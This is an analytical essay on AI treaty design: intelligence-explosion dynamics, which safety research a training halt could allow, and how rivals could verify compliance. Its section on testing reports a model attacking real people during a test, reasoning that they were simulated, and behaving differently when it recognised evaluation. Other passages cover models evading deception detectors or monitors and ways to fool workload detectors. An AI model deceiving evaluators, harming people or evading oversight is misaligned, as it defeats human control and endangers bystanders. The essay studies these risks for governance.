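Suppose that AI does all of a laboratory's research, and the laboratory doubles the number of chips it runs on. With twice the research effort, the AI finds better algorithms than it otherwise would have. Let *r* be the number of times these discoveries double its efficiency. A more efficient AI can do more research on the same chips, so the gain leads to *r*² further doublings, then *r*³, and so on. Counting the extra chips as the first doubling, research capacity doubles

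1 + *r* + *r*² + *r*³ + … = 1/(1 − *r*)

times. This is the same sum as for a dying chain of fissions. If *r* is 0.5, the total is two doublings, so the laboratory ends up with four times the capacity it would have had without the new chips. If *r* is 0.9, the total is ten doublings, or about a thousandfold. If *r* is 1 or more, the sum has no limit, and the gains continue until something outside the model stops them.

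*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* sets out a fuller version, which recent studies have borrowed from economics. If *A* is the efficiency of AI software and *L* is the amount of research labour, *A* improves at the rate

d*A*/d*t* = δ*L*^λ*A*^(1−β)

where δ measures how productive researchers are. The exponent λ is at most 1, because twice as many researchers will duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β is positive, because good ideas become harder to find. When AI does the research, labour is the computing power *C* multiplied by the efficiency *A*, so the equation becomes

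d*A*/d*t* = δ*C*^λ*A*^(1+λ−β)

A lasting doubling of research labour in the first equation eventually yields λ/β doublings of efficiency, so λ/β is the *r* of the simple model. Each doubling comes faster than the last if *r* is above 1, while below 1 the AI keeps making discoveries but each doubling takes longer. Eth and Davidson (2025) estimated the returns to software research and concluded that progress could well accelerate once AI could do all of that research.

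The two sides of *r* = 1 are far more alike than the two sides of *k* = 1, although the thresholds look like counterparts mathematically. If λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, *r* is 1.2 and progress accelerates. If the two numbers are swapped, *r* is about 0.83 and progress slows. If the first doubling of efficiency takes six months in both cases, the second would take 5.6 months in the accelerating case and 6.4 months in the slowing one. A thousandfold improvement would take 45 months in the first case and 84 in the second. A rival would have good reason to fear either, and a treaty that permitted the slower one would not have prevented much.

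The nuclear line is sharp because chain reactions go through many generations very quickly. Reactions with *k* at 1.01 and 0.99 look similar after ten generations. But compressed plutonium can go through 1,000 generations in ten millionths of a second, by which time the first reaction has grown about 21,000-fold and the second has almost vanished. A generation of AI takes far longer. Software around a model can change in days, but training a new model may take months and making better chips may take years.

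*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* argues that earlier models neglected this generation time. In the equations above, *A* reaches infinity at a definite date whenever *r* exceeds 1. If improvement comes in separate rounds, this can happen only if the length of the rounds shrinks toward zero fast enough. With rounds of two years, one year, six months and so on, infinitely many would fit into four years. In reality, rounds would have some minimum length because training and testing a model takes time. Growth could still be faster than exponential, but rivals would have at least one minimum-length round in which to notice each advance.

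### What a reactor can and cannot teach

Yudkowsky used the Chicago reactor to introduce the question of whether AI could improve itself explosively, though he added that he was not arguing by analogy. The reactor's neutron multiplication factor, *k*, was 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes until Fermi shut it down after 28 minutes. Output grew this slowly because about 0.6% of the neutrons came out late, from the decay of fission products. The prompt neutrons, which are released at once, had a *k* of only 0.9946, too low to sustain the reaction by themselves. If their *k* had been 1.0006, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, puts the margin between a useful reactor and an exploding one at about 0.65%.

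AI also has fast and slow loops. Companies sell AI services, spend the money on chips and use the chips to train better AI. This loop can sustain itself, but it is slow because it depends on factories, customers and construction crews. Yudkowsky uses "prompt critical" for an AI that can quickly reinvest its gains without waiting for new chip factories, for example by rewriting its own software. A red line at "self-sustaining improvement" would therefore have to specify which loops it covers. The ordinary growth of the AI industry might already violate a line that covered every loop. If the line covered only software, inspectors would have to separate the effects of better algorithms from those of more chips.

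Yudkowsky considered three outcomes. AI research might run into diminishing returns ("fizzle"), speed up gradually with the rest of the economy ("combustion"), or take off ("explosion"). His earlier essay *Hard Takeoff* argues that improvement should either stall or accelerate sharply, because steady improvement would require exactly the right rate of diminishing returns. A commenter objected that growth can have any rate, with no natural division between fast and slow. The two worked cases above support this objection, at least for the first few years. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* also finds a wide range of possibilities between exponential growth and growth that reaches infinity at a definite date.

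Removing plutonium from a device lowers *k*, but a government that removed chips from a laboratory under a treaty would lower *C* without changing λ or β, so *r* would stay the same. With λ at 0.6, cutting the chips to a hundredth would slow research about sixteenfold. That delay would be valuable, but a process with *r* above 1 would still accelerate. This conclusion assumes that research needs only labour. If AI researchers also need large experiments to find out which ideas work, a shortage of chips could slow them much more, and might bring *r* below 1.

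Companies also look for ways around limits, and a capable AI might too, whereas uranium, as Yudkowsky points out, doesn't look for a way around the control rods. A limit on chips gives both companies and such an AI a reason to work harder on algorithms, and algorithmic progress already weakens a compute limit over time.

### Trying to measure *r*

To measure *r*, a laboratory would need to know how much research effort it had put in and how much better its AI had become. Even for past progress, *r* can fall above or below 1 depending on what counts as effort. A threefold yearly gain in efficiency is about 1.6 doublings. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that the training compute of leading models was growing four- to fivefold a year, or 2 to 2.3 doublings. If research effort grew at that rate, *r* was 0.7 to 0.8. If effort means the number of researchers, and that number doubled every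 year, *r* was 1.6. These calculations are rough and assume steady growth.

The published estimates are also less independent than they look. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, a follow-up to Eth and Davidson's paper, reports that both papers rely heavily on figures from Besiroglu and others (2024). Any error in those figures would affect both papers' estimates.

By August 2026 AI systems were helping to write the code for new models and running experiments to improve them, according to *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, and leading companies were talking about giving them more of the work. This is good evidence that the loop exists, but it doesn't reveal *r*, because people were still part of the loop. If progress speeds up in a year when a company has better AI, more staff and more chips, it is hard to tell how much each contributed. A cleaner experiment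 would be to keep the staff and chips fixed, let AI improve its own software for several rounds, and check whether the gains grew or shrank. A ban on automated AI research would also prohibit this experiment, which is the most direct way to measure *r*.

Even a perfect experiment would leave open the question of what to measure. The economic models track efficiency, or how much AI labour a given number of chips can supply. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that this describes an explosion of labour rather than of intelligence. An AI could also become smarter, but there is no agreed scale for saying that one system is twice as intelligent as another. An *r* based only on efficiency would probably understate what AI could do.

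Foreign governments would have even less evidence. Visitors with a neutron detector could learn something about *k* from a single experiment, but a government would need years of a rival's research records to estimate *r*, and the rival would have strong reasons to keep those secret.

### Which line to use

| Possible line | Is it clear? | Can rivals check it? | Is it close to the danger? |
|---|---|---|---|
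| Training compute | Yes | Yes, for large runs | Loosely, and less so as algorithms improve |
| Approved techniques | Mostly for training, much less for research | Yes in declared runs, barely elsewhere | Indirectly, by slowing better algorithms |
| Measured capability | Only with agreed tests | Only during or after training | Yes |
| Fully automated AI research | No, because automation comes by degrees | With difficulty | Yes, but research may become dangerously fast before it |
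| *r* above 1 | In theory | No | Less than the nuclear comparison suggests |

None of these lines is both easy to check and closely tied to the danger. A treaty would probably have to set its legal limit in training compute and treat the other lines as reasons to change that limit. For instance, if models in the monitored range passed a test for a worrying capability, the parties could lower the limit.

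They would also need to limit the use of existing models. The MIRI draft concentrates on training on the grounds that, as of August 2025, existing AI did not obviously do enough research to bring superintelligence much closer. It warns that AI able to automate much of its own development would require controls on use as well, and that these would probably be more invasive and harder to verify. The move towards automated research in 2026 makes that warning more pressing. A ban on new training would do little about recursive self-improvement that began with AI already in the data centres.

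The parties would then have to agree on a numerical limit. The nuclear test ban set its limit at zero, but zero is not realistic for AI training, since it would outlaw even a student's small model and most of the applications the draft is meant to protect. Any higher limit will favour the country with the best algorithms, which can get the most from each permitted operation.

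## Which safety research could be permitted

Much safety research would need no exemption from a limit on training compute, because researchers can do it on models that already exist. They would need an exemption mainly to train large models, invent training methods or have AI do research. Rivals would find this work the hardest to accept.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) groups research by purpose, with separate chapters on assessing risks and on developing trustworthy systems. That works for planning research, but a treaty would do better to sort projects by what they need and what they produce, because a rival has no reason to trust what a laboratory says about the purpose of its research.

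| Research | Access and compute | Does it change a model's weights? | Could the results strengthen a rival? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studying the internals of existing models | Full access to the weights; low to moderate compute | Usually not | Slightly, and they may help someone remove safeguards |
| Evaluations and red-teaming | Permission to run the model, sometimes with safeguards off; low to moderate compute | Only if testers train it further | Yes, if they reveal weaknesses or better ways to use the model |
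| Training small models with deliberate flaws | A new small model or a public one; low compute | Yes | Slightly, though a saboteur could copy the flaws |
| New training methods for alignment | Small models at first, then large ones; high compute to confirm a result | Yes | Often |
| Using AI to automate alignment research | The most capable models available; high compute | Not the AI researchers' own, but their experiments train other models | Yes, more than any other kind |

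A model's weights matter because Scher and colleagues define training in the MIRI draft as any process that optimises them. This includes fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples) but not prompting.

### What each kind of work involves

Researchers who study a model's internals record the numbers that pass through it and look for patterns that correspond to ideas or plans. They need the weights, so a company that keeps its weights secret must either do the research itself or give outsiders access. Recording the numbers does not change the model, but researchers often train small extra networks to translate the numbers into something people can understand. Training takes about six operations per weight for each example, so a network with a billion weights and ten billion examples takes about 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. About 170 such networks would together exceed 10²² FLOP, the threshold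 at which monitoring starts under the MIRI draft. Scher and colleagues do not explain whether the compute for separate networks should be added together. The findings can also do harm, since someone who knows which internal pattern makes a model refuse dangerous requests could use that knowledge to disable the refusals.

Evaluators give a model tasks to find out what it can do, and red-teamers try to make it misbehave. Running a model takes about two operations per weight for each token (a word or part of one). Giving a model with 100 billion weights 10,000 tasks of 100,000 tokens each would therefore take 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, none of which counts as training. Testers may still need a monitored data centre for large models, because the 16 H100 chips that anyone could keep unmonitored have 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total. A model with a trillion weights would fill 1,000 gigabytes at one byte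 per weight.

Evaluation can also uncover new abilities. If testers found a better way to prompt an old model, the model would become more useful to anyone who learned the method.

Other researchers train a model to have a flaw, such as a hidden goal, and then check whether their methods can find or remove it. This can take very little compute. Training a model with a billion weights on 20 billion tokens takes 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or about two hours on 16 H100s at half their peak speed. Planting a flaw in a public model with 100 billion weights might take only ten million tokens, or 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. The flawed model is no more capable than the original, so a rival would gain little from it. A saboteur, however, might want to know how to plant a flaw that nobody can find.

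New training methods are harder to classify. Some safety methods also make models more capable. Training on people's ratings of answers, for instance, turned erratic text generators into useful assistants. Researchers also need large models to test whether a method works. Scher (2026) notes in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that many ideas do well in small experiments but poorly at larger scale. The evidence comes from capabilities research, but safety methods probably have the same problem. If developers follow the common rule of thumb of training on about 20 tokens per weight, the largest new model they could train without oversight under the MIRI draft would have about 9 billion weights, and the largest they could lawfully train at all would have about 91 billion.

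A laboratory would automate alignment research by running thousands of copies of a capable model to propose experiments, carry them out and interpret the results. The same copies could also work on improving AI.

### Carve-outs, controlled research and prohibited research

Article IV of the MIRI draft would let the treaty's technical body authorise carve-outs for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and anything else its director considered safe. The United States and China could each veto any carve-out. A carve-out might give training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP a presumption of approval. It might also allow runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, which the draft otherwise bans, if the body oversaw them.

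The nuclear test ban has no exception for warhead safety tests. France and Britain wanted one but gave it up. A state could have used such tests to improve its weapons, and the same objection applies to a large AI training run, whatever its stated purpose.

Scher and colleagues do not define "safety evaluation". Evaluators usually run a finished model without training it, so they would rarely need an exception to a limit on training. The exception might be for further training that brings out a model's hidden abilities. It might also let a laboratory train a new, more powerful model to find out whether it is dangerous, which is very close to what the agreement aims to prevent.

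The carve-out clause has two other gaps. It mentions the 10²⁴ limit on training new models but not the lower limit of 10²³ on further training of existing ones, which safety researchers would probably reach first. It also makes no exception to the whitelist of approved techniques. A laboratory might therefore get permission for a very large training run but have to wait for a separate decision before using a new alignment method in it.

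Article VIII divides restricted research into controlled and prohibited research. Governments would have to monitor controlled research and let the body review it. They would have to stop prohibited research, and nobody could lawfully fund, teach, host or publish it.

The draft has no criteria for deciding which research to monitor and which to ban, and no examples of either. The article doesn't mention alignment research. Studying a model's internals would probably be unrestricted, since it doesn't improve training or help anyone evade inspectors. A new alignment method might count as an improvement in how developers train general-purpose AI, and officials would then have to decide whether to monitor or ban it.

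This omission is surprising because the plan depends on alignment research. One condition that Scher and colleagues suggest for ending the halt is an alignment field with a "years-long track record" of solving problems. Scher later studied how governments could verify restrictions on research, but again left open which research to restrict.

Officials could settle the details, since any list would soon be out of date and the draft sets up an office to answer researchers' questions. But uncertainty would discourage lawful work. Scher expects a ban backed by serious penalties, perhaps including prison, to reduce effort on frontier AI research to 1–10% of its earlier level, but calls this figure speculative. Alignment researchers who could not tell whether their work was legal might stop as well.

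Exempting small projects would not solve the problem. Scher cites a study of the algorithmic innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading models of their time. Developers had produced about half of these innovations with fewer than 8 H100-equivalents, or around 10²¹ FLOP. A safety team with a modest budget could therefore accidentally discover a way to make AI much more capable. Under the draft, each government would set up a secure channel for reporting and containing such discoveries. This would help if the team recognised what it had found and wanted to report it.

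### The missing test record

American weapons scientists can check their simulations against data from past explosions of similar warheads, but AI safety researchers have no comparable data for systems that nobody has built yet.

Researchers could still test their methods on existing models. Using only models trained before a certain date, a team could predict how later, more capable models would misbehave, then compare the predictions with their actual behavior. If the predictions held across several generations of models, that would be good evidence that the team's methods would also work on slightly more capable ones. But AI has no equivalent of the physics of fission to show how much further the methods could be extended, and researchers can't check predictions about models more capable than any yet trained.

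Stockpile stewardship supports confidence in warheads close to tested designs, but not in fundamentally new ones. By the same standard, research under an AI ban might justify confidence in existing models and modest variations on them, but it would not justify confidence in superintelligence, which the ban is supposed to give researchers time to understand.

Scher and colleagues expect much harder alignment problems to appear only in systems so advanced that humanity could not recover from a failure. If they are right, nobody could safely run the experiment from which researchers would learn the most.

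Unlike a warhead, an AI may also behave differently when it is being tested. Anthropic looked for signs of this in its Claude models by examining their internals during automated tests of their behaviour. A score of 6 or more on its ten-point scale meant that a model had treated the situation as a test and let this shape a concrete choice. The blog post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 met this threshold in 43% of transcripts, up from 32–36% for three other recent models. It criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without one, outsiders cannot tell whether a model that behaves well in tests would also behave well elsewhere.

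Bad behaviour outside tests may also be getting harder to catch. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that several of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening.

Bad behaviour in a test is informative even if the model thinks nothing is real. During one of the institute's security tests in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack on real people who had nothing to do with the test. Such attacks reach victims through software they trust. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated and gave invalid justifications for this. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.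 Models from other companies produced similar results. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment.

A failed test should therefore worry researchers more than a passed test should reassure them. A safety exemption should cover access to a model's internals as well as tests of its outputs. With output tests alone, researchers would have trouble interpreting a good result, because they couldn't check the internals for signs that the model had classified the situation as a likely test.

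### Whether researchers need the newest models

In 2023, when campaigners wanted to pause the training of AI more powerful than GPT-4, some critics replied that a pause would damage safety research. Engineers rarely get a complex system right at the first attempt, so they have to build it, see what goes wrong and correct it. The critics thought that GPT-4 was already fairly well aligned and that researchers had little left to learn from it. They pointed to the years before 2020, when researchers had no general-purpose AI to experiment on and spent much of their time on theories that the critics considered of little use for modern systems.

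That history is a weaker argument against a halt now, because researchers would not have to go back to pure theory. They would still have the models of 2026, which are far more capable than GPT-4 and clearly have problems. The attack by Mythos 5 counts against the critics' optimism about alignment. But it also supports their main argument, since researchers limited to GPT-4 could hardly have studied an AI that attacks strangers on its own initiative during a test.

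The value of older models depends on whether they already have the faults that would make superintelligence dangerous. If they do, researchers could work on these models for years without training anything larger. If the worst faults appear only in more capable systems, researchers would need either those systems or a theory that could predict the faults.

Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes only for himself, supports slowing AI development and wants the time used for alignment research on real systems. In a 2026 essay he argues that a plan for restraint should stop dangerous projects, let safety research continue, allow harmless uses of AI and provide a way to approve further development once it is safe enough. He imagines restraint as a series of steps, with new safety standards at each level of capability, rather than a single pause that ends when someone declares the problem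 solved.

Carlsmith's case depends partly on how long a halt could last. He calculates that if algorithms kept improving at their recent rate, a secret project with a tenth of a paused leader's computing power could catch up in a little over two years. Progress would probably slow during a halt. He thinks restraint might hold for a few years but is much less hopeful about decades. Human alignment researchers are scarce and slow, so he wants AI to do much of the work. An agreement would then have to give researchers access to sufficiently capable models and enough chips to run many copies.

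Carlsmith also estimates when another year of delay is worthwhile. He puts the background risk of death for people now alive at about 0.75% a year, and the risk that a pandemic or nuclear war will destroy civilisation at about 0.1% a year. Safe superintelligence might reduce both. He concludes that a year of delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from misaligned AI by at least 0.1 to 1 percentage points, depending on how much weight one gives to future generations. At any threshold in this range, a halt that also stopped safety research would be hard to justify for long, because it would hardly lower the risk from AI.

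Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, who advocate a ban, would instead use the time to make people more intelligent, so that they can solve a problem that may be too hard for anyone alive today. Carlsmith expects biological methods to take more than a decade, because scientists would have to develop them and then wait for the enhanced people to do the research. Even these people might eventually have to experiment on real AI systems, and governments would again have to decide which experiments to allow.

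A halt could start with strict limits and let researchers apply to exceed them. If a safety team could not make progress without a larger experiment, independent scientists could check its reasons and the technical body could provide the computing power. The MIRI draft gives the body much of the authority it would need. But researchers would have to justify each request, whereas Carlsmith would design the agreement from the start to help them make progress.

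### Whether AI could do the research

Scher and colleagues doubt that automated alignment research would work soon enough for a short pause to be sufficient. They point out that the companies pursuing it have not published detailed plans. They accept that it might succeed if developers were much more careful than they are today, but call relying on it "an irresponsible gamble".

One worry is that the first AI systems to match people in every area might be unable to solve alignment quickly. More capable systems would have a better chance, but building them would increase the danger that the research was meant to remove.

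This is a strong objection to handing the whole problem to AI, but a weaker one to using AI for parts of it. Many alignment experiments consist of writing code, running tests and sorting through results, and AI could speed these up without any deep insight into superintelligence. A halt could permit automated research only with existing models, which would avoid the risk of building stronger ones, though the existing models may not be good enough.

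Scher and colleagues also doubt that people could trust the results. Trust would require either that the AIs doing the research are already aligned, or that people can get useful work out of misaligned AI. Scher and colleagues consider both unlikely and think it would be hard to be justifiably confident in either.

People can check some alignment work without trusting whoever did it. If researchers hide a flaw in a model and an AI finds it, they know the answer is right because they put the flaw there. They could compare several AI systems this way and keep the best methods. But they would have no known answer to check a proposal to align superintelligence against. A subtly wrong proposal might look convincing, and Mythos 5 gave invalid justifications for its attacks, which is a reason to read an AI's explanations with suspicion.

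Carlsmith would start without waiting for confidence. He thinks technical work makes a difference in some realistic futures, with or without a halt, and that learning to make automated alignment researchers safe is an especially valuable part of it. He would agree with MIRI to abandon this work only if he were highly confident that humanity could not survive without a ban lasting decades. Both sides accept that alignment may be very hard. They disagree more about whether a long ban could hold and whether AI capable of helping with alignment would be too dangerous to use.

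### Three invented proposals

Suppose three laboratories submit proposals to the technical body set up by the MIRI draft. The reviewers are a supporter of Carlsmith's approach, a sceptic from MIRI and an official from a rival country.

One laboratory wants to build a lie detector. It will study the internals of a public model with 100 billion weights and train 20 small networks to recognise signs of deception. Training the networks takes 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP in total and does not change the public model's weights. All three reviewers would probably class this as unrestricted, but they might still disagree about publishing the detector. A developer could train a model against it until the model learned to deceive without setting it off, so the sceptic might want to keep the details secret. The rival official might insist on seeing them, since a secret detector would help only the country that had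 it.

Another laboratory wants to plant a hidden goal in a public model with 400 billion weights and test a new training method for removing it. Further training on 5 billion tokens takes 1.2 × 10²² FLOP. This is just above the monitoring threshold, so the run needs approval, and the laboratory's method is not on the whitelist. With 4 billion tokens, the run would fall below the threshold and need neither approval nor a whitelisted method, although the restrictions on research could still apply.

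Carlsmith's supporter would class this project as controlled research and let it go ahead under monitoring. The other two might class it as prohibited, because a method that reliably removes an unwanted goal might also instil a wanted one, making AI more persistent on long tasks of any kind. The reviewers could ask the laboratory to apply the method to an unflawed copy of the model and measure whether its general abilities improved. But they would still have to agree on how much improvement was too much, and the laboratory would already know how to use the method by the time they had the results.

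The last laboratory wants to run 5,000 copies of an existing model for six months to design and carry out alignment experiments. If each copy uses 100 billion weights per token and processes 100 tokens a second, they perform 10¹⁷ operations a second in total, or 1.6 × 10²⁴ in six months. That is more than the draft allows for training any new model, but none of it counts as training. The work would need at least 50 H100s even at top speed, so the laboratory would have to do it in a monitored data centre. If each experiment stayed below 10²² FLOP, the project would not need a carve-out from the training limits.

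This proposal would divide the reviewers most. Carlsmith's supporter would see it as the main reason for a halt and would give the laboratory more chips if it needed them. The sceptic would refuse, arguing that nobody could be sure the copies' most important conclusions were sound. The rival official would see the project as almost exactly the automated AI research that MAIM's clearest red line forbids, with no exception for safety research. The laboratory could offer to limit the copies to a list of approved questions. This might satisfy the official, but only if their government could check which questions the copies were working on.

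## Whether rivals could trust the exemption

Before a government let a rival's laboratory run thousands of AI agents on alignment research, it would want to know that the agents were really doing that research and that the rival had no secret project elsewhere. Inspectors inside the laboratory could help verify the declared work, but they would learn nothing about an undeclared data centre.

Distant seismometers can detect most of the secret tests that matter under the test ban, because a nuclear explosion big enough to be useful usually shakes the ground. An AI experiment produces no signal that travels that far. Scher's June 2026 study of restrictions on AI research lists 28 measures that governments could use instead.

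| Target | Number of measures | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Covert projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, spying, interviews, search warrants, sting operations |
| Declared organisations able to do restricted research | 12 | Resident auditors, AI code review, pre-registered plans, monitoring of chip factories |
| Declared chips | 5 | Reviews of training code and data, monitoring of what AI models write |
| Spread of dangerous AI | 3 | Better security for model weights and algorithms |

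Governments could quickly start on the least technical measures, including whistleblower channels, interviews and signed statements of compliance. Methods for checking chips need much more research.

### Checking the declared work

One of Scher's proposals would put full-time auditors from an international verification body inside selected laboratories. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Their job is easier than an AI auditor's would be, because engineers write down a reactor's operating limits in advance. An auditor in an alignment laboratory would often have to decide whether unfamiliar code made a model safer, more capable or both. A few auditors also could not read everything thousands of AI agents wrote.

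An AI system could screen all the laboratory's code, and perhaps its experiment logs and documents, and report only suspected violations, such as a new training algorithm. Foreign inspectors would not have to see the rest. But they would need proof that the laboratory had submitted everything, and they would need to know that nobody could trick the AI and that it would not sabotage the check. Each side would probably distrust a reviewer that the other had built. Each could run its own, but this would produce more false alarms. If each reviewer wrongly flagged 10% of honest projects and their mistakes were independent, together they would flag 19%.

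Laboratories could also register their research plans before starting. A team that wanted to obey the rules would find out early if its plan broke them, and a team caught doing unregistered work would find it hard to claim a misunderstanding. Hospitals already register clinical trials in advance, though Scher thinks automation could make the process much faster for AI. But it may not be clear from a plan whether a new alignment method will also make AI more capable. Auditors could still compare the plan with the laboratory's code and its use of chips.

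American companies have recently agreed to a different kind of auditor. In September 2026 six of them signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). In December the companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). The accord is nonbinding, according to *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (Political Wire, 2026).

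These auditors may reassure Washington, but they would do little to reassure Beijing, which has no part in choosing them and no right to their findings. American weapons laboratories likewise check one another's warheads, which gives the president more confidence in the arsenal but does not show Russia that the experiments in Nevada stay subcritical. The companies' auditors will look for unsafe models, whereas a treaty inspector would look for prohibited research, which might produce a safe model. The accord could still help later, if companies get used to keeping records that an outsider can follow.

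### What the chips are doing

Inspectors could count a laboratory's chips and install cameras as soon as the laboratory let them in. Checking what the chips are computing is harder. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, judged that the vast majority of the methods they reviewed needed years of research, though physical access could often make up for missing technology.

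Inspectors could rerun part of a declared workload and check whether the results match. They would need a data centre that both sides trusted not to leak the code, and none exists. A simpler option is to restrict the cables. A group of 128 chips could have fast links to one another but only a slow link to the outside, enough for answering users' questions but too slow for joining a large training run. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could probably do this with minor changes to existing equipment. They also estimate that one design for a secure processor, which would sit beside each AI chip and monitor it, could be ready for use with existing chips in under two years.

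In 2024 they expected that inspectors would struggle to identify a state's workloads from signals such as power consumption. Experiments since then have been more encouraging. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, recorded power draw, temperature, memory use and other readings once a second on nine models of chip. Their software distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy and wrongly flagged about 3% of the other work as training. Accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% on the hardest disguises, which were new to the software. The readings also come from the chip, so a state that owned the chips could falsify them unless the hardware was tamper-proof.

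A sensor outside the chip avoids that weakness. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) measured the electric current a chip drew. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, reports that that study recognised training with 97% accuracy on model families new to its software.

Kimpson instead used a method that needs no examples of cheating. The software learned the pattern of the current during permitted work and raised an alarm when the current departed from it. It caught all 188 episodes in which the chip switched secretly between permitted work and training, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. The experiment used one chip and a model with only 168 million weights, and the simulated cheater did not adapt to the detector.

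Kimpson also tested a serious weakness in the method. Inspectors must first record the permitted work to teach the software what is normal, and a dishonest operator could run some training during the recording. Adding 90 seconds of training to the half hour of recordings that set the alarm threshold hid one kind of secret training completely. The detector then raised no alarm on lawful work either, so nothing would have warned the inspectors that it was broken.

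One false alarm per detector every 8.8 hours would also be too many in a large data centre. With a separate detector on each of 10,000 chips, there would be over 1,100 false alarms an hour. Inspectors would therefore have to look for patterns across many chips, which should work better for detecting a large training run than a small one.

Even a perfect detector of this kind would show only whether a chip was training a model or running one. A chip probably draws much the same current whether its model is studying deception or designing a successor. To verify automated alignment research, inspectors would have to monitor what the agents wrote. Companies already use AI classifiers to look for dangerous requests, and Scher thinks extending them to AI research would be fairly easy. Proving to a foreign inspector that the classifier covered everything would be much harder, and users or the agents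 themselves might disguise the work.

Inspectors could at least get a more complete record. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes fingerprinting all the data that enters and leaves a group of chips. Inspectors could use the fingerprints to help check what the operator had declared, but someone would still have to decide whether the declared work was allowed.

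### Finding a hidden project

Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem of all, partly because they can be small. About half the innovations in two leading models could have been developed on 8 H100s, according to Scher, who takes the figure from Barnett (2025), *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, which catalogued 36 of these innovations. The MIRI draft treaty would leave twice that many chips unmonitored. Even at half their top speed, 8 H100s would take less than three days to perform 10²¹ operations, roughly the total that Scher gives for these smaller innovations. Nine of the 36 took a negligible amount of computation, although some of those nine needed many chips for a short time.

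These figures leave out failed experiments and much of the later work testing whether ideas succeeded at a larger scale, so the innovations took more computation than the figures suggest. On the other hand, the researchers had plenty of chips and little reason to use them sparingly. Barnett also found that, excluding innovations that needed almost no computation, the amount behind a typical innovation was growing about 2.5-fold a year. If the trends continued until 2028, the median innovation would take around 1,000 H100s and 10²⁴ operations, which would be much harder to hide. But a ban would give researchers a strong incentive to find experiments that need less computation, and Barnett's data cannot show how well they would succeed.

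A better method found in secret is less useful without a large cluster to use it on. If inspectors checked the training code on monitored clusters for unfamiliar methods, as Scher recommends, the secret project would need a large data centre of its own. Scher and Thiergart think governments would have more success tracking chips from the factory than searching for buildings, because few companies make the most advanced chips. Chips that left the factory before tracking began would be harder to account for. A sudden improvement in a country's public models might also reveal secret research, but a careful cheat would not release the improved models.

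People may be the best source of evidence about a hidden project. Scher suggests anonymous channels for whistleblowers, asylum for them and their families, and large rewards. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays financial fraud whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010.

AI agents could make it less likely that an insider reports a secret project. Suppose a project employs 200 people, and each has an independent 1% chance of reporting it in a given year. The chance that at least one does so is about 87% (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰). If AI takes over most of the research and only ten people remain, the chance falls to about 10%. The research that most worries a rival would therefore have the fewest potential witnesses.

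### How much to reveal

A government may refuse inspections even when it has no violation to hide. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, give the example of Iraq, which had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams, and the office responsible for hiding the weapons programmes also protected Saddam Hussein from assassination and coups. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and the lack of reassuring inspections contributed to the 2003 war.

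Coe and Vaynman argue that inspectors must see enough to deter cheating, but not so much that their government would gain more by exploiting the information than by keeping the agreement. If no level of inspection meets both conditions, an agreement that depends on inspections is impossible.

They express the first condition as an inequality. Suppose that a cheat has a chance λ of succeeding in a given period, at a cost of *k*, and that inspectors have a chance τ of catching an attempt that has not yet succeeded. Let *G* be how much better off the cheat would be after succeeding than if inspectors caught it, and *S* the most that the other side could offer as a reward for compliance. Leaving out a small discount for delay, cheating does not pay if

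[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ λ*G* − *k*

In a hypothetical case, let *S* be 10, *G* be 40 and *k* be 1. If λ is 0.1, inspectors need at least a 22% chance of catching the cheat in each period. If λ is 0.2, they need about 63%. AI that speeds up research would raise λ, so inspections that were adequate when the parties signed an agreement might be far too weak a few years later.

Inspectors can also safely see less of an AI project than of a warhead program. A spy who copied a model's weights could run the model as soon as suitable chips were available, whereas one who learned how a warhead worked would still need plutonium and a factory to build it. A new training method might also be easy to steal, because it could fit on a few pages.

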